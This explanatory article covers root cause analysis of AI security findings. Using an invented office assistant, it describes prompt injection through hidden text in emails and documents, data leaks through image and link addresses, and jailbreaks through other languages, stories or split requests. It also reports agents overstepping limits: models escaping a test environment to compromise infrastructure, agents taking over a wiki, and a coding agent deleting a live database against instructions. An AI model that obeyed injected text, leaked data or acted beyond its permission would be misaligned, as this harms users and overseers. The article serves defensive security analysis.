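# Root cause analysis across AI security findings

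## What an AI security assessment finds and what counts as a root cause

Root cause analysis is the search for the conditions behind a failure, in order to remove them and prevent similar failures. Investigators in aviation, healthcare and industry use it after accidents. In AI security, it starts with an assessment, in which testers attack an AI system or use it in ways its builders did not plan for, and record what goes wrong. The result is usually a list of findings. Each finding documents one way the system failed, or one way someone could make it fail, with the evidence for it.

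When findings are presented as a list, engineers tend to fix them one at a time. If an assistant obeyed a malicious email, an engineer can block that email and close the finding, but a differently worded email may work just as well. Root cause analysis is meant to identify the conditions that several findings share, the controls that were missing, and the repair that would remove those conditions.

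### The system under assessment

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) count everything deployed with the model as part of the system: prompts, safety policies, document search, memory, connections to tools, monitoring and human operators.

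The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model on how to behave. The scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its inputs and carries out its tool calls. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. Permissions determine what the tools can reach, and data sources such as mailboxes, shared drives and web pages supply text that the model reads while it works. The system also includes people, such as the administrator who sets the permissions and the employee who clicks "approve" without reading.

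Assessors do not always examine the whole system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming, the adversarial testing of AI systems, has narrowed to flaws in the model and neglects the surrounding system and the organisation that runs it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published exercises and found no agreement on scope or criteria, and no standard for reporting results. Scope limits which causes can be traced afterwards, because a test of the model alone will never find a cause in the permissions. Some causes have little to do with AI. Microsoft, whose red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products, describes a video application in which an outdated component allowed a well-known attack on web servers.

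### Twelve findings from an invented office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, calendars and shared documents, browses the web, searches the company's files, runs code and sends messages. Testers spend two weeks on it and report twelve findings. They repeat each attempt 20 times and note how often it works. The assistant, the findings and the counts are invented.

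| Finding | Test | What happened | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Hidden instructions in an email | The assistant followed them while summarising the inbox | 14 |
| F2 | Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation | The assistant followed them while listing the day's meetings | 2 |
| F3 | Hidden instructions in a shared document | The assistant followed them while answering a question about the document | 9 |
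| F4 | Hidden instructions on a web page | The assistant followed them while researching a supplier | 6 |
| F5 | Private data in the address of a remote image | The user's screen loaded the image, and the outside server received the data | 11 |
| F6 | Private data in the address of a link | The chat program fetched a preview of the link, and the outside server received the data | 8 |
| F7 | Private data in an outgoing email | The assistant sent the email without asking for approval | 5 |
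| F8 | A search for confidential files | The search returned files that the user may not open | 20 |
| F9 | Code that reads company storage | The code tool ran with the service's own credentials, not the user's | 20 |
| F10 | A forbidden request in another language | The assistant wrote a phishing email that it refuses to write on a plain request | 7 |
| F11 | The same request as a scene in a story | The assistant complied | 12 |
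| F12 | The same request in pieces over several messages | The assistant complied | 4 |

The number of findings on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. Feffer and colleagues noted that testers with limited time sometimes repeated the same kind of attack because it was easy, and left harder areas alone. Four findings about hidden instructions may reflect a serious weakness, or they may reflect testers repeating an attack that worked. Working out how many separate causes lie behind the twelve findings means grouping them, which needs its own method.

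### Findings, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. A finding is evidence that such a weakness exists, but it may not identify the weakness. F9 comes close to identifying it, because it shows that the tool uses the wrong credentials. F1 shows only that the assistant followed instructions in an email, and the weakness that allowed this is still unknown.

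*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls events that could plausibly lead to an incident "hazards", and most findings from a test environment describe hazards.

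The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that makers of large models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. If a hospital ran the same assistant, and a clerk happened to stop an outgoing email full of patient records, that would probably qualify.

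Testing can itself cause an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

### From symptom to systemic pattern

F1 is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system treats as an instruction. Suppose the email contained a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwarded the contract.

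The symptom is the visible failure, here a contract in a stranger's mailbox. The immediate cause is the last step before that failure, when the model called the email tool in response to text that only the attacker had written. Contributing factors are conditions that made the failure possible or more likely, and this case had several. The scaffold put the email and the user's request in one block of text, with no reliable marker between them. The assistant could read the whole mailbox and write to any address, nobody had to approve the message, and the mail filter had let the attacker's email through.

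A root cause is a contributing factor whose removal would prevent a whole class of failures, not just the one the testers observed. Deleting the attacker's email would stop only the observed attack. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would keep contracts from being forwarded, provided that users read what they approve, but it would not stop an injected instruction from falsifying the summary. Preventing outside text from triggering actions or altering the task would stop both failures, along with others that no tester has tried. The missing separation between outside text and the user's instructions is therefore the better candidate for the root cause.

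The choice of root cause depends on which class of failures the analyst wants to prevent. An analyst concerned about company data leaving by email, for whatever reason, could defend the missing approval step as the root cause, since its absence would also matter when the assistant simply misunderstood its user. Some accident investigators doubt that any single condition should be called the root cause.

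Several findings form a systemic pattern when they share a cause in design, training, configuration or organisation. F1 to F4 look like one because all four involve hidden instructions in material that the assistant reads, but this similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause. The calendar invitation and the web page might reach the model through different parts of the scaffold, in which case fixing one path would leave the other open.

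Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the scaffold, come from development and stay the same between uses. Contextual factors are specific to each use and include the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does, and are the causes closest to the incident. In their example of an agent that sends user data to a third party, poor cleaning of inputs is a system factor and the malicious web page is a contextual one. The developer can address the first by improving the cleaning, and whoever runs the agent can address the second by keeping it away from known malicious sites. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors are sometimes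 hard to separate, and advise analysts to classify a factor in whichever way best helps them find a fix.

Some failures are much easier to trace to a cause than others. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed these replies to one change in the system prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the flattery, in which case no single change was at fault.

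### Why AI findings are harder to trace than software bugs

A programmer who finds a bug can usually reproduce it, trace it to the faulty line of code, fix it and rerun the same test. This roughly works for F8 and F9, because both occurred in all 20 runs and some setting or piece of code assigns the wrong access rights. Findings that involve the model's own behaviour are harder to debug this way.

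The same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because a language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from likely continuations. This makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. F2 worked in 2 of 20 runs. If its true rate is one in ten, an engineer who changed nothing would still see ten failed attacks in a row about 35 per cent of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

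The model also has no faulty line of code to find. Its response to an input depends on a very large number of numerical parameters set during training, and no one can tell from reading them which ones made it follow the email. Microsoft attributes prompt injection to the fact that AI models often have trouble distinguishing system-level instructions from user data. This general trait explains why such attacks are possible, but not why the email worked 14 times and the invitation twice.

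Blocking one wording of a request leaves similar wordings unblocked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe how attackers get past filters by changing the formatting, script, word boundaries or language while keeping the meaning, and they consider filters that check only the wording fragile. A variant is a new failure with the same cause as a known one but a different surface form. F10 to F12 may be variants of one another because they present the same request in different ways. A filter for stories would resolve F11 but would not affect F10 or F12.

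A repair can also address the wrong part of the system. Private data may leak from the model's parameters, its working text, a document store or a log, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that each needs its own defence. Training a model not to repeat what it has memorised does not fix F8, where the search returns files the user is not entitled to see.

The evidence needed to find a root cause is often missing. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues note that these usually omit the agent's written reasoning, which could show how an injection succeeded. An outside analyst may therefore know little beyond the symptom.

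### Who asks for root causes

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue a red team raises, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix causes no new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is only for show. European law makes the firmest demand. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The article does not mention root causes, but Measure 9.2 of the Code of Practice does. It lists nine items that a signatory must report to the best of its knowledge.

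Item 8 is "a root cause analysis". It must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Because this wording centres on the model, an error like F9, where the tool had the wrong credentials, fits more naturally under item 3, the chain of events.

The root cause analysis can come later than the initial report, which covers only items 1 to 7. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. While the incident stays open, the provider adds what it has learned at least every four weeks. The full set of items is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved,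 which the Code's glossary defines as the point when the provider has adopted corrective measures. A provider may therefore choose its repair first and deliver the root cause analysis up to 60 days later. That order is sensible in an emergency, but the timetable does little to ensure that the analysis guides the repair.

Commenting on the Code's third draft, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final text names the contents of the analysis but still gives no method. It sets standards of rigour for model evaluations and suggests repeating the evaluations many times under varied conditions, but does not extend those standards to analysing incidents.

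Later documents have not supplied the missing method for root cause analysis. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, which, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, follows the Code's list of required information. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, repeats the root cause item in the Code's own words and mentions no method. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on serious incidents concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that it expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models. In July 2026 a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed monitoring models after release and disclosing web crawlers, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The European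 Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who within a company answers for risk, but does not cover how to conduct an investigation.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A month later, a spokesman confirmed that it was examining an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The reporting duty covers few companies, since the drafters of the Code assumed between 5 and 15 providers. It would not cover the company behind the invented office assistant if that company had only built on another firm's model. The twelve findings would not be serious incidents in any case, because they came from a test and caused no harm.

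Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and to give investigators access to them on request.

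## Recording findings and grouping them by cause

To group findings by cause, assessors need the same logs that investigators want after an incident. Two findings can look alike in a report but have different causes, and often nobody recorded the detail that would tell them apart, such as which version of the scaffold was running or whether a filter was on.

### What a record needs to contain

In F1, the assistant followed hidden instructions in an email. That description is enough to open a ticket but not to compare F1 with F2, where hidden instructions in a calendar invitation worked far less often. A record that allows the comparison might look like this.

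| Field | Entry for F1 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | System prompt, user's request and email, in the order in which the scaffold assembled them | Did the email and the invitation reach the model in the same way? |
| Versions and settings | Model, system prompt, scaffold and sampling settings | Did something change between the two tests? |
| Tool calls | One call to the mailbox and one to the email tool, with arguments and results | At which step did the run go wrong? |
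| Permissions | Read the whole mailbox, write to any address | What else could the same mistake have done? |
| Trials | 20 runs, 14 successes, all 20 transcripts | How precise is the success rate? |
| Defences | Mail filter on, no alert; no approval step for outgoing mail | Which controls failed, and which were absent? |
| Unknown | The model's reasoning before it called the email tool | What should the next test capture? |

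Fourteen successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 48 and 85 per cent, and two successes in 20 with a rate between about 3 and 30 per cent (95 per cent intervals by Wilson's method). The ranges do not overlap, so anyone who proposes a shared cause for F1 and F2 has to explain why the rates differ. With only three runs of each, the testers might have seen two successes and none, which would have been weak evidence of a difference.

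The entry on defences matters because an attack that a filter stopped and an attack that the model ignored look the same in a column of outcomes. Testers who don't record which one happened may conclude that the model resisted an attack that the filter stopped.

A record should also list the attack separately from the weakness it exploited. Microsoft's red team describes its findings with separate entries for the actor (malicious or benign), the techniques, the system weakness and the impact. This lets an assessor fill in the technique and the impact on the day of the test and leave the weakness blank until there is evidence for it.

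### Three kinds of factor and the evidence for each

Ezell and colleagues break down their system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors further, and match each to the information that could reveal it.

| Factor | What it covers | Information that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | System documentation, change logs, logs of each part of the scaffold |
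| Contextual factors | Definition of the task, tools, information the agent meets | User prompts, retrieved material, tool versions, access requirements, tool errors |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution of actions | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning and actions, with timestamps for both, help with all three kinds. Exact settings and access to the same model version mainly help reconstruct the event.

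Cognitive errors are the least familiar of these factors. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook a page that already exists (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one was available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). These labels describe flaws in behaviour and do not imply that the agent thinks as a person does. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence for such errors, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

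Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. It resembles F1 because hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any click by the user. They could identify a factor of each kind from public information. The scaffold did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output, the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. Public information did not show which of these the model had done, but the repair would depend on it. Better marking of outside text might help a model that confuses the sources and do little for one that complies knowingly. To find out which happened, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation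 of Copilot's defences before and after Microsoft's patch.

Logs can disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. They suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete ones, for longer periods where the agent handles money or other sensitive tasks. Testers who run their own assessment can save every transcript from the start.

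### The Agent Incident Registry and what its counts measure

Consistent records are harder to make when the events happened at other organisations and the only evidence is published accounts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue built under these conditions. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a human curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a source the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation that supports it. They left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they lacked such a source.

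The registry records demonstrated capability separately from realised harm. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The registry lists this as realised harm. It lists EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. If a source omits a detail, the field stays unknown, since a safeguard, for example, may have existed even if the report doesn't mention one.

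| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 per cent) involve realised harm. This share mostly reflects how many researchers' reports are in the collection. It can't be used to estimate the chance that an agent's failure does damage, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unpublished. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share is 24 per cent. Leaving out one research website raises it to 31 per cent, because the site supplied 75 of those records and none involved realised harm.

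The same problem distorts comparisons within the catalogue. Among those 336 records, harm appears in 8 per cent of those involving simple assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy.

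One person made or settled the initial labels, and a second then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This can catch slips and omissions, but it cannot show whether two people would independently choose the same label, because the reviewer starts from an answer and only decides whether to object. Kumar and colleagues therefore publish no agreement statistics. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they label it.

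The missing fields limit the tracing of causes more than the review does. The sources do not describe how the safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases, and the level of tool access could not be established in any of them. The registry is useful for finding precedents and situations that a test suite has overlooked, but it seldom shows why a defence failed.

### Sorting findings into known weaknesses

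Once assessors have adequate records, one way to group findings is top-down, by matching each finding to an entry in an existing list of weaknesses. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the best-known list for software, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has more than 900 entries. A companion catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual vulnerabilities in specific products. MITRE uses the term "root cause mapping" for linking such a vulnerability to the weakness behind it.

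Much of the advice in MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* is about wording. Vulnerability descriptions often state what an attacker gains ("gain privileges") or what kind of attacker it takes ("unauthenticated remote attacker"). Neither phrase names a weakness, whereas "missing authentication" does. The invented findings have the same fault. F8 is described as a search that returned files the user isn't allowed to open, which is an impact. The weakness would be something like a missing permission check.

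CWE entries come in four levels of increasing detail, called Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. (A CWE Variant is a narrowly described weakness, not a variant of an attack.) MITRE wants analysts to use Base or Variant entries where possible, because these are specific enough to act on, and never to use a Category, which only groups entries that have something in common. MITRE also recommends checking the result with a colleague who has slightly different skills.

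In April 2026 MITRE added a view for AI, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which contains 17 weaknesses, only four of them specific to AI. CWE-1427 describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's directives, and F1 to F4 fit it well. CWE-1426 covers a product that does not adequately check a model's output against its security or privacy policy, which fits F5 to F7. Ordinary software weaknesses cover F8 (CWE-862, missing authorisation) and F9 (CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges).

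F10 to F12 do not fit any entry on the list well. An analyst could file them under unchecked output, but that would not explain why the model refuses a plain request and grants the same request inside a story. MITRE concedes that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, and says that much recent research has focused on the attacks. It adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in all kinds of software.

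More practitioners seem to be adopting the CWE approach. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), the head of the CWE programme describes root cause mapping as an increasingly regular part of vulnerability disclosure. Many flaws in privately built software never receive a CVE number, and the invented assistant's flaws probably wouldn't either, but its owners could still use CWE entries in their own records.

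Security teams also use lists of attack techniques, which are not grouped by cause. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the main one for AI, groups techniques by tactic, each something "the adversary is attempting" to do, such as gaining access to a model. An attacker can use one weakness for several of these aims, and the same technique can exploit different weaknesses in different products. A longer list of techniques therefore does not necessarily mean more weaknesses to repair. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a single project had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

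ATLAS is still useful to defenders. When MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw, it mapped the attackers' steps and looked for "chokepoint" techniques they relied on. A company that cannot change the agent might block attacks at such a point. The agent's developers would still have to find out why the technique works.

### Building groups from the findings

The alternative is to start with the findings and build the groups from them. A common way to do this is what social scientists call open coding. The analyst reads each transcript and attaches a short label to each thing that went wrong, reusing earlier labels where they fit. Along the way, the analyst merges labels that turn out to mean the same thing and splits any label that covers two different things. The work stops when new transcripts no longer require new labels.

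The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, classifies failures in systems where several AI agents work together. Six expert annotators examined 200 conversation traces from seven open-source frameworks, with traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

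MAST's 14 labels group symptoms reliably, as the high agreement shows, but investigators still have to do most of the work of tracing those symptoms to their causes. For example, the label "step repetition" describes what a reader sees in the transcript. An agent might repeat a step because the scaffold dropped the earlier part of the conversation, or because the model ignored the result of its first attempt, and the two problems would need different repairs.

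Some MAST labels also do not apply to other kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different parties and keep their information private. Three MAST labels have no counterpart there because they presuppose a shared process, and some failures, such as a capability that no other agent discovers, have no equivalent in MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fits two of three observed failures into MAST. No single MAST entry describes the third, in which agents that were supposed to reach a consensus had anchored on the midpoint.

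IBM faced a similar sorting problem with ordinary software in the early 1990s. A full root cause analysis took about one person-hour per defect, and a small product release could have a thousand defects. IBM told its developers to do these analyses around 1991, but little over a year later they had almost stopped. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) proposed a method that took no more than four minutes per defect. "Orthogonal" means that the classes do not overlap, so each defect belongs in only one.

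The programmer who corrects a defect assigns it one of eight types, based on the correction. An assignment defect takes a few changed lines to fix, a checking defect is a failure to validate data, and a function defect is serious enough to need a formal design change. The other types are interface, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. The programmer also records whether something was missing or incorrect. Chillarege and colleagues based the type on the correction because programmers know what they have just changed, whereas asking them where in development the error arose would have collected opinions.

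They separately recorded what had brought each defect to light, which they called the trigger. This proved useful for a class of errors that corrupted the main memory of IBM's MVS operating system. The most common trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of the permitted range, and careful reading of the code was a cheaper way to find those than testing on many hardware configurations. Such tests would have made sense if unlucky timing had set off the errors, as engineers commonly believed, but timing was the trigger in only 12.4 per cent of cases.

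The distinction between trigger and type suits AI findings. F10, F11 and F12 have three different triggers (another language, a story and a request split into pieces) but may share one type. Testers know the trigger on the day of the test but can't assign the type until the finding has been corrected, which helps to explain why assessment reports are so often sorted by attack. The method works less well when the correction is another round of training. Training changes many parameters at once, so its success is weak evidence of what was wrong before.

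Grouping by response can also obscure causes entirely. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) extracted the measures that organisations and authorities took after AI incidents from 6,893 news articles and sorted them under 32 labels. Their categories include legal action and "avoidance and denial". IBM's method works because a correction has to fit the defect, but a lawsuit or a denial doesn't have to.

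Assessors can use software to group large collections of findings. A typical program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. But descriptions may be similar for reasons unrelated to cause. In the office assistant, F1 involves an email with hidden instructions, F7 an email that leaks private data, and F10 a phishing email. A program could easily put all three in a group about email, though they probably have three separate causes.

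*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) shows the effect in 16 clusters of failure descriptions from agents that had to solve puzzles together. Many of the clusters have names tied to a particular puzzle. One covers words that do not fit, mostly in a crossword, and another covers unchecked mappings, mostly in a cipher. The study then assigned the clusters to a few underlying stages and put both of these in the stage it calls grounding. Assessors could reduce the problem before clustering by removing the names of tasks and file types from the descriptions, or by comparing sequences of tool calls instead of prose.

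Language models can also assign the labels, but *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several models given the same outputs and definitions of failure could still disagree on the finer categories.

### Three tests of a grouping

A proposed group is a hypothesis about a shared cause, whichever method produced it. One way to test it is to check whether a single change eliminates every finding in the group, or at least cuts every success rate sharply. If a fix stops the attacks by email, document and web page but has no effect on the calendar invitation attack (F2), then F2 belongs elsewhere or has a second cause. The change should, as far as possible, leave findings outside the group as they were, because a change as broad as switching the assistant off would remove all twelve findings without showing how they are related.

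Assessors should also be able to use a group to predict a failure that nobody has tested yet. They should write the prediction down before they run the test, since almost any result can seem to fit afterwards. The grouping is more convincing if they can also predict from the suspected cause where the attack will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as feasible to predict a system's most likely MAST failures from its configuration alone, but only at the coarse resolution of the paper's experiment.

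The remaining test is whether independent assessors put the findings in the same groups. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who put most findings in one large group will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two assessors sort 20 findings into four groups and agree on 16, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. One puts 10, 6, 2 and 2 findings in the groups, and the other puts 10, 5, 3 and 2. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, the expected agreement would be (10×10 + 6×5 + 2×3 + 2×2) / 400, which is 0.35. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.69, which means the assessors achieved 69 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

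The correction for chance agreement can be large. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the language model that MAST uses for labelling matched the experts with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. If both figures describe the same judgements, chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to its own failed runs and obtained 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the main label. Without an estimate of chance agreement, that result cannot be compared with the kappa of 0.77.

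Kappa has limits in a small assessment. With twelve findings, changing one label moves the raw agreement by about eight percentage points. The standard version also assumes one label per finding, but failures often have several causes. The Agent Incident Registry, for example, assigns an average of 2.14 codes from a common list of agent risks to each of its 451 records on software agents. Two assessors who both sort by attack technique will also agree closely without having identified any cause, so agreement is best treated as a check on whether the definitions are clear.

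### Four patterns in the twelve findings

The findings from the office assistant fall into four candidate patterns.

| Findings | Suspected shared cause | One change that should remove them | Prediction to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F4 | Nothing reliably separates outside text from the user's instructions | Prevent outside text from triggering actions or altering the task | Hidden instructions in the name of an attached file will work |
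| F5 to F7 | No control checks where private data is going | Send all outgoing data through one check of content and destination | Private data will also leave in a web search query |
| F8 and F9 | Tools act with the service's rights instead of the user's | Apply the user's rights to every tool call | A calendar search will show colleagues' private meetings |
| F10 to F12 | Refusal depends on the form of the request | Judge what the user would receive, across the whole conversation | The same request will work as a table to fill in |

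The case for each pattern has a weak point. In F1 to F4, the calendar invitation's low success rate is still unexplained. F5 to F7 involve three programs: the user's screen loads the image, the chat program fetches the preview and the assistant sends the email. They share a missing control more than a faulty part, and only a new checkpoint that covers all three would pass the removal test. F8 and F9 are easy to test, but F8 might come from an outdated list of access rights in the search index. If so, applying the user's rights would not help until somebody updated the list. The proposed change for F10 to F12 is the least certain to work, because every message in F12 may look harmless on its own.

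Sorting by attack technique would have hidden most of this. If the testers used hidden instructions to produce F5 to F7 as well, seven of the twelve findings would appear under prompt injection. The company might then fix the injection and assume the leaks were fixed too, although the assistant could still send private data to the wrong address by mistake. F10 to F12 could count as three techniques, and the company might build a separate filter for each. F8 might not appear at all, because an employee who types an ordinary search is not attacking anything. Failures without an attacker are common enough to matter. The Agent Incident Registry has 92 records of them, and 87 of those involved realised harm.

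Sorting by severity causes a different problem. Suppose the company rates F1, F7, F8 and F9 as high because they expose the most data, and repairs only those. It would fix the access rights but leave five findings open in the first two patterns, along with whatever causes them. F2 would probably rank near the bottom because it succeeded in only 2 of 20 runs, but an attacker can keep sending invitations until one works. Severity is still a sensible guide to what to repair first if the company rates whole patterns. F2 would then be as urgent as F1 as long as they appear to share a cause.

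## Methods of tracing causes taken from accident investigation

Each of the four patterns in the office assistant has a suspected cause, which has causes of its own. In F1, somebody designed a scaffold that mixed outside text with the user's request, somebody approved the design, and somebody decided that outgoing mail needed no approval. Accident investigators have several methods for tracing these earlier causes, and they can reach different conclusions from the same facts depending on the method they use.

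### Five whys

The simplest method is to ask repeatedly why something happened. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, illustrated it with a machine that had stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing was short of oil. The pump supplying the oil drew too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because metal shavings had got in where a strainer was missing. A new fuse would have restarted the machine only for a while, because shavings could still have got into the pump.

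The analyst states the problem, asks why it happened, and puts the same question to each answer, about five times in all. For F1 the chain might run like this:

1. Why did a stranger receive the contract? The assistant emailed it to him.
2. Why did the assistant email it? It followed an instruction hidden in an incoming message.
3. Why did it follow the instruction? The scaffold put the message and the user's request in one block of text.
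4. Why did the scaffold do that? Its developers thought of email as material to summarise, not as a possible source of commands.
5. Why did nobody correct them? The company had no review for hostile input before release.

This takes ten minutes and leads to a better fix than blocking one email. But a colleague could answer the second question by saying that nobody had to approve the message. The next answers might be that managers wanted the assistant to work unattended and had promised customers that it would. Both chains of answers are accurate, but they lead to different fixes.

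Alan Card's *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) argues that healthcare should abandon the five whys. An accident usually has several causal paths, and the method follows only one. The number five is arbitrary, and the answers are limited to what the people in the room already know or assume. In a popular teaching example, the National Park Service saves a crumbling monument in Washington by switching its floodlights on later, so that they attract fewer insects. Card found that the usual version names the wrong monument and that the repair did not last.

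Unlike the fault in Ohno's machine, an attack on an AI system may work only some of the time. The email worked in 14 of 20 runs, and neither chain explains why it failed in the other six.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows several possible paths to a failure in one diagram. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining them with gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each event does not occur and subtracts the product from one.

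In this example, the top event is "an outsider receives the contract", and an attacker sends one email and also tries to plant one shared document. The mail filter misses one such email in ten, and the attacker succeeds in planting the document one time in twenty. Both of these figures are invented. The other two rates come from the tests, in which the assistant obeyed the email in 14 of 20 runs and the document in 9 of 20.

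- Email route (AND): 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07
- Document route (AND): 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225
- Either route (OR): 1 − (0.93 × 0.9775) ≈ 0.091

Because there is no approval step, the chance that the contract leaves is also about 9 per cent. Closing the email route completely would reduce it to 2.25 per cent. An approval step where users approve the request without checking one time in five would reduce it to about 1.8 per cent, because the step sits above the OR gate and covers both routes. An investigator using the five whys would not have found that an imperfect control on both routes can reduce the risk more than completely closing one.

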